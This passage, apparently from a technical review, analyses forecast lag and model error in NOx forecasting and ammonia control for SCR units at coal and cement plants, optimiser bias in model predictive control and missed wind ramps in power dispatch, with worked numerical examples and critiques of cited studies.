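Qian and Qian (2026), in *When Does Forecasting Reveal Temporal Structure?*, explain why such results are weak evidence that a model has the right delay. Past readings of the output already contain much of the information an earlier input would add, so a model with the wrong delay can forecast almost as well as one with the right delay. In steady operation, their errors barely differ. The delay matters much more at a transition, because past readings don't yet show the effect of the input change.

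A long record can still identify the right delay. Qian and Qian show that each reading adds evidence against a wrong delay, equal to half the relative increase in squared error that the delay causes. If the wrong delay raises the squared error by 1 per cent of the noise variance, each reading adds 0.005 to the natural log of the odds against it, and reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes about 920 readings. That is about two and a half hours at 10-second sampling, provided the delay stays constant for that long and the inputs change enough to reveal it.

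When the delay varies, engineers need either a separate estimate for each regime or a model that adjusts the estimate. The adaptive window in Zhang and Wang's network is meant to make this adjustment. *ATEMPO* (2026) estimates how the delay between two variables changes over a recording without refitting the model for each part. Its tests of changing delays used three synthetic systems with known delays. Its estimates depend on position in the recording, so engineers would still have to relate them to load or gas flow before using them on new data.

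### Avoidable and unavoidable lag

Suppose a batch of coal with more nitrogen reaches the burners while load, coal feed and air flow stay the same. Li and colleagues note that the control system at their plant had no live measurement of coal quality, although they expect changes in quality to affect the coal and air flows eventually. The NOx reading would show the new coal before those flows respond.

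With a measurement delay of 60 seconds and a shift of one standard deviation, even an ideal forecaster would need about 150 seconds to recognise the change. On a plot of its four-minute-ahead forecasts, the change would appear about six and a half minutes late, because each forecast is issued four minutes before the time it covers. Training cannot reduce this lag; only a faster NOx analyser or a new instrument, such as an online coal analyser, could.

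The opening example is different because the coal feeder sped up 90 seconds before the NOx in the duct rose. A forecaster that received the feeder's speed could have predicted the rise before it happened, so all 70 seconds of lag were avoidable. If the same rise had come from a change in coal quality, the analyser's 60-second delay would have been unavoidable, and the developer could have removed at most the other 10 seconds.

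To tell the two cases apart in a real plant, an engineer can list past transitions and note when the load command, fuel feed, air flow, oxygen and NOx readings each began to change. A signal helps only if it changes first and reaches the forecaster in time. The engineer can then train the forecaster with and without that signal and compare how early each version responds to transitions held out of training. If the signal makes no difference in a handful of transitions, the test may have been too small.

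At coal plants, much of the lag during load changes is probably avoidable. In one event, Liu and colleagues' model, which uses load, air flow, oxygen and other boiler readings, showed a rise in inlet NOx about 100 seconds before the analyser did. They attribute all of this lead to the analyser's delay, but that delay was measured at 60 seconds. The other 40 seconds probably arose because the boiler readings changed before the NOx in the duct did.

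Li and colleagues also found that many boiler variables had a correlation of only about 0.2 with inlet NOx at steady load but about 0.8 when load was changing. These signals are therefore most informative during transitions, when they are needed for forecasting. But a correlation doesn't show which variable moved first, so it can't replace the timing test.

### What happens during load changes at coal plants

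Simulations suggest that load changes can push NOx over the limit even when control works well in steady operation. In *An improved control strategy for a denitrification system*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2023) modelled a coal-fired plant with its original ammonia control. Simulated outlet NOx exceeded the limit by 14.2 mg/m³ when load was falling and by 6.8 mg/m³ when it was rising.

*Enhancement of SCR denitrification control strategy considering fluegas temperature fluctuation* (2024) identifies changes in gas temperature as a critical cause of peaks in outlet NOx. Temperature affects how fast the catalyst removes NOx, so a perfect forecast of inlet NOx would not prevent the peaks entirely. A neural network predicted the temperature in the SCR unit, and the control strategy used this prediction. In simulation, the highest outlet NOx fell from 56.0 to 48.6 mg/m³ when load was falling and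 from 54.1 to 49.4 mg/m³ when it was rising, bringing both below China's limit of 50 mg/m³.

Three studies with real plant data compared forecast errors at steady load and during load changes. The table gives root-mean-square errors in mg/m³, before any correction.

| Study | Forecast | Steady load | Changing load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Outlet NOx, 10 seconds ahead | 1.5 | 4.4 |
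| Liu and colleagues | Inlet NOx, from boiler readings | 6.9 | 26.8 |
| Li and colleagues | Inlet NOx, 90 seconds ahead | 5.4 | 30.3 |

The errors were three to six times as large during load changes. The studies are not fully independent, because Yan's and Liu's papers share authors and cover almost the same load range, so they may describe the same unit. Larger errors also don't prove lag. Liu and colleagues' forecast, for example, was mainly too high after the load rose. Li and colleagues checked whether the forecast moved in the same direction as the readings, and their agreement score fell from 0.83 at steady load to 0.41 during large changes.

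Li and colleagues developed a forecaster that combined a convolutional network with an LSTM, using 812,000 records taken every five seconds from a 330-megawatt unit. It used the last 60 seconds of data to predict inlet NOx 90 seconds ahead. Because its errors were large when load changed, they blended the forecast with the current reading. The blended signal matched the readings best when shifted by 25 seconds, so they report an average of 25 seconds of advance notice.

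That advance notice is relative to the analyser's reading, which lags the gas itself. Li and colleagues give 60 seconds as a typical measurement delay. If their analyser had this delay, the blended signal was still about 35 seconds behind the NOx in the duct. An accurate version of the original 90-second forecast would have been 30 seconds ahead of the NOx.

The paper's formula for the blend gives the reading 70 per cent of the weight, but its conclusion gives the forecast 70 per cent. The formula fits the results better, because a signal with 30 per cent of its weight on a value 90 seconds ahead should lead by about 27 seconds during a steady ramp. If the formula is correct, most of the improvement in accuracy probably comes from comparing the blend with a reading it already contains. Blending cut the error during load changes from 30.3 to 10.5 mg/m³, and giving the reading 70 per cent of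 the weight should by itself cut it to about 30 per cent of the original, or 9.1.

The control benefit is even less certain. Li and colleagues simulated 500 seconds of operation, and the 28 per cent reduction in the deviation of outlet NOx was from 0.146 to 0.104 mg/m³. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, which used data from a larger unit, outlet NOx had a standard deviation of about 5 mg/m³. Li and colleagues' simulated plant stayed too close to its setpoint to show how much 25 seconds of notice would help a real one.

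### Measuring the error after a change point

Zhang, Chen and Wang (2026), in *L-Drive*, measured how forecasters respond to sudden changes in general time series. They built an artificial series that rises slowly and jumps between two levels at irregular times. After each jump, two standard networks kept predicting values near the old level, and their errors took several steps to fade.

Zhang, Chen and Wang describe this inertia with a simple approximation,

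$$\hat{y}_t \approx \rho\,\hat{y}_{t-1} + g(x_t),$$

where $g(x_t)$ is the contribution of the newest reading and $\rho$ is the share of the previous forecast that carries over. After a jump, the remaining gap shrinks by a factor of $\rho$ at each step. They fitted $\rho$ to two networks on four datasets of electrical transformer temperatures and got values from 0.34 to 0.91. At 0.34, the forecast closes 90 per cent of the gap in three steps. At 0.91, it takes about 24.

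A high $\rho$ is evidence of lag only when the real variable has just jumped. When the variable changes slowly, its successive values are similar, so even a perfect model's forecasts will have a high $\rho$.

Zhang, Chen and Wang designed their network, L-Drive, to respond sooner. It calculates the differences between successive readings, filters out those that look like noise, and feeds a summary of the rest to the forecaster along with the original series. To test it, they took the largest 10 per cent of changes in each dataset and added up the absolute errors around them, counting only the part above the model's average error elsewhere. They call this total ExcessAUC.

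| Dataset | L-Drive | TimeBridge | iTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer temperature (ETTh1) | 37.5 | 45.7 | 43.8 |
| Electricity prices | 1.10 | 1.84 | 4.14 |
| Weather | 13.3 | 14.5 | 17.3 |
| Solar power | 14.9 | 16.0 | 15.7 |

L-Drive's excess error was 5 to 40 per cent lower than that of the better of the two other networks. Excess error is an imperfect measure of lag, however, because a forecast that jumps at the right time but not far enough also accumulates it. The largest 10 per cent of changes will also include many ordinary fluctuations. *Position* (2026), a paper that criticises general-purpose forecasting models, proposes counting the steps until the error returns to its level before the change, which measures the delay more directly.

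None of the datasets came from an industrial plant under control. L-Drive uses only past readings, so it can reduce the lag after a change appears in the data but can't anticipate the change.

### Leading signals and separate models for each regime

The most direct remedy for avoidable lag is to give the forecaster a signal that changes before the variable being forecast. In a power station, this might be the grid's load command, the coal feed or the start of another coal mill. The signal may predict the timing of a change better than its size, as in Liu and colleagues' study, where the forecast was too high after the load increase. It also doesn't help when the change has another cause, such as the quality of the coal.

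Engineers can also train a separate model for each regime, so that the full-load model learns the full-load delay. This works best when a fast signal, such as the load command, selects the model. If the control system has to infer the regime from NOx readings, the detection delay returns. Splitting the data also leaves less to train each model on, and the transition between two regimes may not resemble either one.

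*Prediction of NOx Emissions in Thermal Power Plants* fits its model to past records that resemble current conditions, rather than using fixed regimes. It uses a moving window of recent data to detect when conditions have changed and the model needs updating.

The design of such a window affects its lag. Yan and colleagues classified their records as steady or changing with a window of 200 readings, or 33 minutes. They counted a period as changing if the load varied by more than about 8 per cent of its average. In live use on an 800-megawatt unit, that rule would detect a change only after the load had moved by about 66 megawatts, and could keep reporting a change for half an hour after the load had settled.

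### Updating the forecaster online

Engineers can also use a forecaster's recent errors to correct its next forecast. Yan and colleagues add a correction to each new forecast. The correction is the sum of 30 per cent of the latest error and 70 per cent of the previous correction. During load changes, this cut the root-mean-square error from 4.4 to 1.2 mg/m³.

The correction builds up gradually. If a regime change makes every forecast 10 mg/m³ too low, the correction is 3 mg/m³ after one reading, 5.1 after two, and passes 9 only after seven readings, or 70 seconds. The forecasts also look only 10 seconds ahead, so each error is known almost at once. With an analyser delay of about a minute, even an accurate forecast of the next reading describes gas that passed the probe about 50 seconds before the forecast was made.

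At longer horizons, forecast errors are known too late to help with the transition that caused them. A four-minute forecast can't be fully scored until five minutes after it is made, because the analyser takes another minute. Fentazi, Ameur and Ksentini (2026), in *Training on the Future*, found that many evaluations of online updating omit this wait and let the model learn from outcomes that have not happened yet. This inflated the apparent gains of simple updating methods by up to 110 per cent.

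Fentazi and colleagues enforced the wait in four published methods and tested them on five public datasets. All four methods improved the forecasts on one dataset. On each of the other four datasets, at least one method made the forecasts significantly worse, and the largest significant improvement on any of them was half a percent. Further delay made the forecasts even worse on one strongly drifting dataset. On that dataset, repeating the last reading also beat both of their own forecasting models when those were not updated.

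Online updating works better for slow changes, such as an ageing catalyst, than for a load change that is over within minutes. It may make forecasts worse if the model adapts to one regime just as the plant returns to the previous one.

### Losses that penalise late forecasts

Developers can also penalise timing errors during training, as the DILATE loss described earlier does. But DILATE penalises early and late steps alike, and in a plant one may be much worse than the other.

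Suppose a step in NOx is equally likely to come in each of the next ten minutes, and the plant's operators consider each minute of lateness three times as bad as a minute of earliness. The forecast should then step at minute 3, the first minute by which at least a quarter of the probability has accumulated. It would be early seven times in ten. Averaged over all cases, its lateness would be only 0.3 minutes and its earliness 2.8 minutes. That may suit an alarm, but a controller that injected ammonia on the same forecast would often start minutes too soon and increase ammonia slip.

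The timing penalty changes which errors the forecaster makes, but the time of the step remains just as uncertain. The penalty can reduce lag only if the inputs contain early signs of the step that the forecaster was not already using.

Training on squared error already rewards the model for using that notice. Suppose 2 per cent of the training data come from transitions, with typical errors of 30 mg/m³ there and 5 elsewhere, much as in Li and colleagues' tests. Transitions then account for 42 per cent of the total squared error but only 11 per cent of the absolute error. A developer who trains on absolute error can restore the reward by giving transitions more weight, but too much weight will make the forecaster react to noise when the plant is steady.

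## What happens when a controller acts on the forecast

Some argue that a forecaster with a low average error can still be unsafe in control because the average hides brief, large errors. On this view, the controller responds to those errors with wrong actions, which do harm before anything corrects them. Others usually reply that feedback corrects the errors and that interlocks, which shut equipment down when a reading passes a limit, catch whatever feedback misses.

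The earlier examples leave little doubt that an average can hide large errors. Whether those errors do harm depends on which forecasts the controller uses, and how. For example, the forecast that put outlet NOx at 20 moles instead of 27 was right about inlet NOx, injected ammonia and slip. A feedforward controller that doses for inlet NOx would therefore inject the right amount of ammonia. A controller that aims for 27 moles at the outlet would respond to the forecast of 20 by cutting the ammonia by about 7 moles, and about 34 moles of NOx would leave.

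### A late ammonia dose

Suppose the NOx concentration entering an SCR unit jumps by 200 mg/m³, stays there for ten minutes and drops back. The gas flow is 500,000 m³/h. The feedforward controller is meant to remove all the extra NOx, and its forecast is perfect except that it is one minute late.

In the first minute the ammonia flow doesn't rise, so the extra NOx leaves untreated:

$$200\ \text{mg/m}^3 \times \frac{500{,}000}{60}\ \text{m}^3 = 1.67\ \text{kg}.$$

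If outlet NOx starts at 35 mg/m³, a one-minute rise of 200 mg/m³ takes it to 235, above China's limit of 50. That minute adds only 3.3 mg/m³ to the hourly average, so the plant may still comply if the regulator judges hourly averages.

When the NOx drops back, the higher ammonia flow continues for a minute. Plants usually report NOx as if it were all nitrogen dioxide, which weighs 46 grams per mole, so 1.67 kg of NOx is about 36 moles. The surplus is therefore 36 moles of ammonia, or 0.62 kg. Its concentration in one minute's gas is about 97 parts per million (ppm), or 32 times a slip limit of 3 ppm.

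The catalyst partly offsets both errors. The ammonia it already holds can remove part of the NOx in the first minute, and it can absorb part of the surplus later. But to keep slip within 3 parts per million, the catalyst would have to release the surplus over at least 32 minutes or hold it until more NOx arrived and reacted with it.

The problem would not show up in the average error. If this is the only event in a day of one-minute forecasts, only two of the 1,440 forecasts are wrong. The root-mean-square error for the day is 7.5 mg/m³, close to the 6.9 mg/m³ that Liu and colleagues' model achieved at steady load. The day's ammonia consumption is also exactly right, because the shortfall and the surplus cancel.

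A controller that took its signal directly from an inlet analyser with a one-minute delay would produce the same error, so the late forecaster is no worse than the ordinary feedforward loop it replaced. It becomes dangerous if operators have relied on it to narrow a margin, for example by moving the outlet setpoint closer to the limit.

Feedback doesn't help much here, because the outlet analyser is also about a minute late. It registers the untreated NOx in the second minute, when the feedforward dose is already right, so the PID controller adds ammonia that the gas doesn't need. Feedback works far better on errors that outlast this delay, such as a steady bias. If the forecaster runs 10 per cent high for hours, the integral term keeps reducing the dose until outlet NOx returns to setpoint.

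However, a late feedforward signal cannot make a stable loop unstable. The ammonia valve doesn't affect the inlet NOx, so the forecast error enters the loop from outside, like any other disturbance, and the loop settles afterwards. This holds only while the forecaster's inputs don't depend on the valve. Zhang and Wang's SCR data include the ammonia flow. A forecaster that uses that flow as an input and also sets it creates another feedback loop.

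### Delay inside a feedback loop

In a feedback loop, a late signal can cause oscillation. A prompt correction opposes the deviation that triggered it, but one that arrives half a cycle late pushes in the same direction as the deviation.

Engineers measure how close a loop is to this condition at its crossover frequency, where an oscillation passes once round the loop without growing or shrinking. The phase margin is the additional lag, in degrees of a cycle, that would make an oscillation at that frequency sustain itself. An extra delay of $\tau$ seconds in a loop with crossover frequency $\omega_c$ uses up

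$$\omega_c\,\tau \times \frac{180^\circ}{\pi}$$

of the margin.

Suppose the crossover frequency is 0.01 radians per second, which corresponds to a cycle of about ten and a half minutes. An extra 60 seconds of delay adds 0.6 radians, or 34 degrees, of phase lag. A loop that started with a phase margin of 50 degrees has 16 left. An extra delay of 87 seconds removes the whole margin, and with any longer delay the oscillations grow until the valve reaches its limits.

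Control deteriorates well before that point. As a rule of thumb for simple loops, a setpoint change causes about 16 per cent overshoot when the phase margin is 50 degrees and about 60 per cent when it is 16 degrees.

A forecaster can introduce such a delay without anyone noticing. Suppose engineers replace the outlet analyser's reading with a forecast of the current outlet NOx. This removes a 60-second measurement delay, so they speed up the loop until its phase margin is back to 50 degrees at a crossover of 0.01 radians per second. The loop works well in steady operation. During a load change, however, the forecast is no better than the analyser's last reading, so the 60-second delay returns. The margin then falls to 16 degrees when the loop has the most to correct, whereas a slower loop tuned for the analyser would have kept its margin.

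Smoothing can have the same effect. A forecast that amounts to the average of the last two minutes' values is about a minute late, so it adds the same 34 degrees of phase lag.

Tuning the loop for the forecaster's lag during transitions is safer than tuning it for the average lag. Halving the crossover frequency halves the phase margin lost to a 60-second delay, to 17 degrees, but the loop then takes about twice as long to correct a disturbance.

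Interlocks limit the worst outcome, but they don't correct bad control. Engineers set interlock limits to protect people and equipment, so a minute of heavy ammonia slip or a steady oscillation in NOx could breach the plant's permit and foul the catalyst without tripping an interlock.

### How an optimiser exploits errors in its model

Because MPC selects the action with the lowest predicted cost, it favours actions whose cost the model underestimates. Suppose 100 actions all have a true cost of 10, and the model's predictions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest of the 100 predictions will average about 7.5, so the selected action will typically cost about a third more than predicted, even though the model is unbiased.

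That mistake is harmless when all the actions are equally good. In the next example, some actions are better than others, and the two models differ only in their predictions for the low ammonia dose.

| Ammonia dose | True cost | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 | 8 | 52 |
| Medium | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| High | 14 | 14 | 14 |

Both models are off by 22 for the low dose, so they have the same squared error. With model B, the controller selects the medium dose, which has the lowest cost. With model A, it selects the low dose, which costs 20 more.

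You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, prove a limit on this loss. Let $D(u)$ be the true cost of action $u$ and $\hat{D}(u)$ the predicted cost, and suppose no prediction is wrong by more than $g$. If the controller selects $\hat{u}$ and the best action is $u^*$, then

$$D(\hat{u}) \le \hat{D}(\hat{u}) + g \le \hat{D}(u^*) + g \le D(u^*) + 2g.$$

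The middle step holds because $\hat{u}$ has the lowest predicted cost. The loss is therefore at most twice the largest error, which for model A is 44.

The largest error has to cover every action the controller might consider, including ones the plant has never tried. An average over past records does not include those untried actions. If the plant had never run at the low dose, model A could have an almost perfect test score regardless of its error at that dose.

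A controller can also choose badly when the model overestimates the cost of the best action. You et al. attribute bad choices only to underestimated costs, but their inequality also includes the error for the best action. If model B estimated the medium dose's cost at 15, the controller would select the high dose and lose 4. If the model underestimates no costs, the loss can't exceed its overestimate of the best action's cost.

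Another test used MPC with networks that predict a compressed version of a system's state. Success rates differed by 14 percentage points between training runs, and the networks' one-step validation error was essentially uncorrelated with success. Success did correlate with a score computed on the states that the controller's candidate actions would reach. None of these tests involved an industrial plant, but the selection effect doesn't depend on the type of system.

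Controllers tolerate errors in predicted disturbances better than errors in the predicted effects of their own actions. Nguyen (2025), in *Empirical Study of Dynamic Regret in Online Model Predictive Control*, simulated MPC on a small linear system and measured its regret, which is how much worse it performed over the run than a controller that knew the future. When only the predicted disturbance was wrong, regret grew more slowly than the length of the run at every error level tested. When all of the controller's data were wrong, including the effect of its actions, regret grew that slowly only with small errors and a long horizon.

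For an SCR unit, that is a reason to forecast inlet NOx, which the ammonia doesn't affect, rather than how the outlet will respond to each dose. But the errors Nguyen tested were independent random noise, which tends to average out, whereas a late forecaster errs in the same direction throughout a ramp. The harder test also corrupted the controller's targets and cost weights, which engineers choose at a real plant.

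### When the most accurate model is not the best one

A forecaster that gives the exact conditional mean for every action can still lead to bad decisions. Suppose outlet NOx is equally likely to be 15 mg/m³ above or below its mean, and the controller uses as little ammonia as it can while keeping the forecast at or below a limit of 50 mg/m³. The controller then holds the mean at 50, so the actual value is either 35 or 65 and the plant exceeds the limit half the time.

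If the forecast is instead always 15 mg/m³ above the mean, the controller holds the mean at 35, the real value is 20 or 50, and the plant never breaches the limit. This second forecaster has a mean squared error of 450, twice the first one's 225, but it leads to the better decision. An engineer could get the same decision from the accurate forecaster by setting the controller's limit to 35.

Anand, Bahari Kordabad and colleagues (2024), in *Optimality Conditions for Model Predictive Control*, work out what a model has to get right. They use the value function $V(s)$, which is the lowest expected total cost from state $s$ onwards. If the plant is in state $s$ and the controller takes action $a$, let $s_+$ be the state that actually follows and $\hat{s}_+$ the state that the model predicts. MPC makes the best possible decisions if

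$$\mathbb{E}[V(s_+)\mid s,a] - \mathbb{E}[V(\hat{s}_+)\mid s,a] = \Delta$$

for every state and action, with the same constant $\Delta$ throughout. In other words, the model has to get the expected future cost right, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the comparison between actions. It doesn't have to get the next state right.

This condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. The exact requirement is that, under the model, all the actions that really are best come out equally good and every other action comes out worse. Training on squared error is not designed to meet either condition.

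In one important case the mean is enough. Suppose the state follows $s_+ = \alpha s + \beta a + w$, where $w$ is random with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and costs are quadratic, so that $V(s) = ps^2 + c$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[V(s_+)] = p(\alpha s + \beta a)^2 + p\sigma^2 + c.$$

A model that predicts only the mean, $\alpha s + \beta a$, gives the same expression without $p\sigma^2$. That term is the same for every action, so leaving it out does not change the decision. This no longer holds if some actions make the outcome more variable than others, or if the cost jumps at a limit.

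Anand and colleagues add that the mean is also nearly good enough for smooth problems in which the plant settles into a narrow range. Holding an SCR unit at its setpoint under steady load, well away from any limit, nearly meets these conditions, which helps explain why MPC often works well with ordinary models. The conditions do not hold when the controller tries to use as little ammonia as the limit allows during a load change.

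A follow-up paper, *All AI Models are Wrong, but Some are Optimal* (Anand, Sawant and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a controller that buys and sells energy for a battery. Random local consumption adds or removes up to 5 per cent of the battery's capacity at each step. Buying a unit costs twice what selling one earns, and there is a heavy penalty for going below empty or above full. The mean model gives the average next charge exactly, as the present charge plus whatever the controller buys. A controller using this model still makes considerably different decisions from the best ones, because the most profitable strategy takes the battery down to its lower limit. An unexpected draw there incurs the penalty, and the mean model never predicts one.

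These results undercut the assumption that a more accurate forecaster makes a better controller, but they don't show that a physically inconsistent one makes a worse controller. The conditions don't include a mass balance, so a model could satisfy them while predicting impossible states. However, Anand and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, some single-valued model leads to the best decisions while predicting only states that could occur.

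Finding that model is harder. The proposed method fits a model to data first, then uses reinforcement learning to adjust it according to how well the resulting decisions work on the real system. Power station operators may not allow that kind of experiment. The conditions also don't readily extend from models that predict one step at a time to forecasters that produce a whole horizon at once, as many plant forecasters do.

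### Learning the wrong effect from plant records

Suppose outlet NOx is $y = d - 0.5u$, where $d$ is inlet NOx and $u$ is the ammonia dose, so each unit of ammonia removes half a unit of NOx. The plant's old controller always injected $u = d$. Every past record then satisfies

$$y = d - 0.5d = 0.5d = 0.5u.$$

A regression of outlet NOx on ammonia gives a coefficient of +0.5, as if ammonia raised emissions.

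On the plant's records, this model has no error. Its forecasts are never late or too smooth, and they satisfy the mass balance as well as the measurements do. It would also pass a test on later data if the old controller was still running. But an MPC controller using this model would cut the ammonia to zero, because with inlet NOx at 100, the model predicts that this will lower outlet NOx from 50 to 0. Outlet NOx would actually rise to 100.

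Wrongly predicting the effects of the controller's own actions is a fourth fault, separate from broken balances, over-smoothing and lag. Scoring a forecaster for those three faults on past records would not reveal it.

Adding inlet NOx as a second input doesn't solve the problem. Because $u$ equals $d$ in every record, the formula $y = ad + bu$ fits perfectly whenever $a + b = 0.5$. The true values, $a = 1$ and $b = -0.5$, fit no better than $a = 0$ and $b = 0.5$.

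Feedback doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the controller can change the ammonia dose by at most 5 per cent at a time. It cuts the dose from 100 to 95 and predicts outlet NOx of 47.5, but the reading is 52.5. MPC commonly corrects for such a gap by adding a constant offset to later predictions. Even with the offset, the model still wrongly predicts that less ammonia will lower NOx, so the controller cuts the dose again. After ten cuts the dose is 60 and outlet NOx is 70.

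Real records, such as the incinerator data described earlier, are less extreme, but very good control can hide the effect completely. If the old controller had injected $u = 2d$, outlet NOx would have been zero in every record, and the regression would have estimated that ammonia has no effect.

Aslanimoghanloo (2023), in *Control-Oriented, Physics-Inspired Data-Driven Modeling and Simulation*, found a case like this in data from a Turkish cement plant. The plant keeps the temperature of its calciner, the vessel that heats the raw material before the kiln, within a narrow range, so the readings are nearly constant and a model can learn little from them about how the temperature responds to fuel and air. Long-range predictions lost more accuracy for this temperature than for the other variables, although Aslanimoghanloo notes that its sensor was also very noisy.

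Engineers can correct this by varying the dose independently of the inlet NOx. If they add small random steps $e$, so that $u = d + e$, outlet NOx becomes $0.5d - 0.5e$. Regressing outlet NOx on $e$ alone gives the correct effect of −0.5. A regression on the total dose $u$ can still give the wrong sign. For example, the coefficient is +0.44 if $d$ has a standard deviation of 20 and $e$ has one of 5.

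Building an ammonia balance into the model would also help, because any ammonia that reacts would then have to remove NOx. This is a stronger reason to use such balances in MPC than their effect on forecast accuracy, which was small once there were enough data.

### Two optimisers tested in simulation

Wu (2025), in *Mechanism-Guided Residual Lifting and Control Consistent Modeling for Pneumatic Drying Processes*, compared four models inside the same kind of model predictive controller. The process is a dryer that carries tobacco through a stream of hot air, and the controller adjusts the air temperature to keep the outlet moisture at its target. Wu developed the models on 63,000 samples from ten production batches but tested the controllers in simulation, with target changes and unmeasured disturbances.

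One model consists of physical equations for heat and moisture, including mass and energy balances. Another is an LSTM trained only on data. The other two add a learned correction to the physical model. The simpler of these bases its correction only on external inputs, such as air temperature and feed rate, while the full hybrid also uses the physical model's estimates of conditions inside the dryer. The full hybrid's training gives extra weight to data near operating limits and keeps long-range predictions from growing without bound.

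| Model in the controller | Total moisture error (%·s) | Control effort | Constraint violations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical equations | 1,458 | 18,700 | 12.5 |
| LSTM | 1,103 | 21,500 | 7.8 |
| Physical, with simple correction | 1,985 | 16,600 | 15.2 |
| Full hybrid | 952 | 14,100 | 1.2 |

The full hybrid did best on every measure. But the physical model, which has mass and energy balances built in, kept to the limits less well than the LSTM, which has none. Correct balances evidently didn't make up for the physical model's other errors. Adding the simple correction made tracking and violations worse still, although Wu's text describes it as an improvement.

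The comparison doesn't show which feature of the hybrid was responsible, because Wu removed the features one at a time but measured the effect only on prediction, not on control. Wu also doesn't specify which model represented the real dryer in the simulation. If it was the hybrid itself, only the controller using the hybrid had a perfect model.

This problem is clearer in the cement study by Fayaz and colleagues, who also built an optimiser that looks for kiln settings with lower NOx. It adjusts seven variables, including fuel rates, air flows and fan speed, by up to 5 per cent each. It is not allowed to increase total fuel, and it penalises combinations unlike those in the plant's history. A learned surrogate model of the kiln, with an average error of 7.4 per cent, predicts the NOx for each combination.

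The projected NOx reductions averaged 34 per cent in 3,761 cases that started at or below 500 parts per million, and 64 per cent in 19 cases that started above it. The same surrogate guided the search and calculated these reductions, so they include any apparent gain from choosing settings whose NOx it underestimated. The system has not yet run on a plant.

In another 158 cases, where NOx started below 250 parts per million, it ended 18 per cent higher on average. Fayaz and colleagues attribute this to the kiln already being close to its lowest emissions. That explains why the optimiser found no reduction, but not why it accepted an increase when it could have left the settings alone. The penalties may have pushed the optimiser towards more typical settings.

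A more troubling explanation is that the starting values were measurements, the final values were predictions, and the surrogate's predictions were too close to the average. High starting values would then appear to fall and low ones to rise even if the new settings did nothing. The results fit this pattern, with the groups that started high, normal and low ending at averages of about 230, 210 and 256 parts per million.

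Fayaz and colleagues also checked that each recommended combination was at least 98 per cent similar to one in the plant's records. This is weak reassurance, because every search began from a recorded combination and could change each variable only slightly. The similar recorded combination may also have had low NOx for another reason, such as different raw material. Fayaz and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of each variable's influence on the surrogate's predictions describes statistical associations, not causes.

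Even if the projections are right, a plant that makes 2.35 million tonnes of clinker, the main ingredient of cement, would save only about $58,000 a year on ammonia. The main benefit would be a cut in NOx emissions of 290 tonnes a year.

### Results from operating plants

Published results from coal plants compare a new control system with earlier operation. They can show that control based on learned models works in practice, but they don't compare forecasters with the same average error but different physical consistency.

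In *DeepThermal*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021) describe a system installed at four Chinese coal plants to recommend boiler settings. They trained a network on one to two years of records to simulate the boiler, then used reinforcement learning to find settings that burn coal more efficiently with less NOx. To keep reinforcement learning from exploiting the simulator's errors, they discarded simulated results that changed too much when the inputs changed slightly, and reduced the reward for input combinations that were rare in the plant's records.

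In tests lasting 1 to 1.5 hours at the Nanning power station, operators applied the recommendations by hand. Combustion efficiency rose by at most 0.52, 0.31 and 0.48 per cent at three loads, while NOx ahead of the SCR unit stayed fairly stable. Zhan and colleagues estimate that a gain of 0.5 per cent would save a 600-megawatt unit more than 4,000 tonnes of coal a year. But the measured gains compare the highest value in about an hour with the value at the start. Efficiency fluctuates, so the highest value would usually exceed the first one even if the recommendations had no effect. The carbon left in the ash, the oxygen in the flue gas and the flue gas temperature also fell, which is better evidence that combustion improved.

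*Long-Term Hybrid AI-Expert Combustion Optimization System for Coal-Fired Electricity Generation NOx Reduction* reports a much longer trial. Neural networks modelled the combustion, an optimiser adjusted more than 80 variables, and rules written by experts took over in adverse conditions. Over two years, the NOx emission rate was more than 22.5 per cent below the baseline, and the system was in service more than 86 per cent of the time. Two years is long enough to include many changes of load and coal, so the result can't be a brief fluctuation, but other changes at the plant could have contributed over that time. Because the expert rules handled the difficult periods, the trial gives little evidence of how the networks alone would have performed in them.

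In the field result closest to the ammonia example, Chu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) used a neural network to forecast NOx and control ammonia injection on a 1-gigawatt unit at a 2-gigawatt coal station (*Operational Hybrid Neural Network Model for NO Forecast and Control*). The standard deviation of outlet NOx fell by about half, from 9.7 to 4.9 parts per million. That is a much larger effect than the 20 per cent in Liu and colleagues' simulation, but how much of it is due to the forecaster depends on how well the previous controller was tuned.

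Emissions became steadier, but average outlet NOx rose slightly, while staying well within the limit of 50 parts per million. Steadier emissions let a plant save ammonia by operating closer to its limit. If the plant keeps its average two standard deviations below 50, the average can rise from about 31 to about 40 parts per million. This reduces the plant's margin when a forecast is late from about 19 to about 10 parts per million.

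## Missed ramps in power dispatch

A chemical plant can absorb a forecast error for a while, but a power grid has little room to do so. The power generators feed in always equals the power customers use plus losses. If wind farms deliver 100 megawatts (MW) less than the dispatcher scheduled, something else immediately supplies the missing 100 MW.

At first, this is the rotating mass of the generators that are still running. They slow down as they give up energy, and the grid's frequency falls with them. Suppose these machines store $E$ = 150,000 megawatt-seconds of rotational energy at a frequency $f_0$ of 50 hertz. If nothing else responded, a shortfall $\Delta P$ of 100 MW would change the frequency at a rate of

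$$\frac{df}{dt} = -\frac{f_0\,\Delta P}{2E} = -\frac{50 \times 100}{2 \times 150{,}000} \approx -0.017\ \text{hertz per second},$$

or half a hertz in 30 seconds. In practice, automatic reserves respond within seconds, and the dispatcher then calls on slower ones to relieve them. If the reserves run out, the operator disconnects customers, which is known as load shedding. A forecast error therefore appears as reserve use, a frequency deviation or shed load.

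A balanced dispatch schedule is little evidence that its wind forecast is accurate, because dispatchers set the other plants' output to make the total add up however wrong the forecast is. The forecast faults that matter most here are lag and over-smoothing.

### A 1,000 MW fall in wind power

Suppose wind output falls steadily by 1,000 MW over 30 minutes, and the dispatcher has scheduled other plants to raise their output exactly as the forecast wind output falls.

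If the forecast is 30 minutes late, the other plants start to increase output only when wind output has finished falling. The shortfall grows to 1,000 MW in the first half-hour and falls back to zero in the second, which leaves ½ × 1 hour × 1,000 MW = 500 megawatt-hours (MWh) uncovered.

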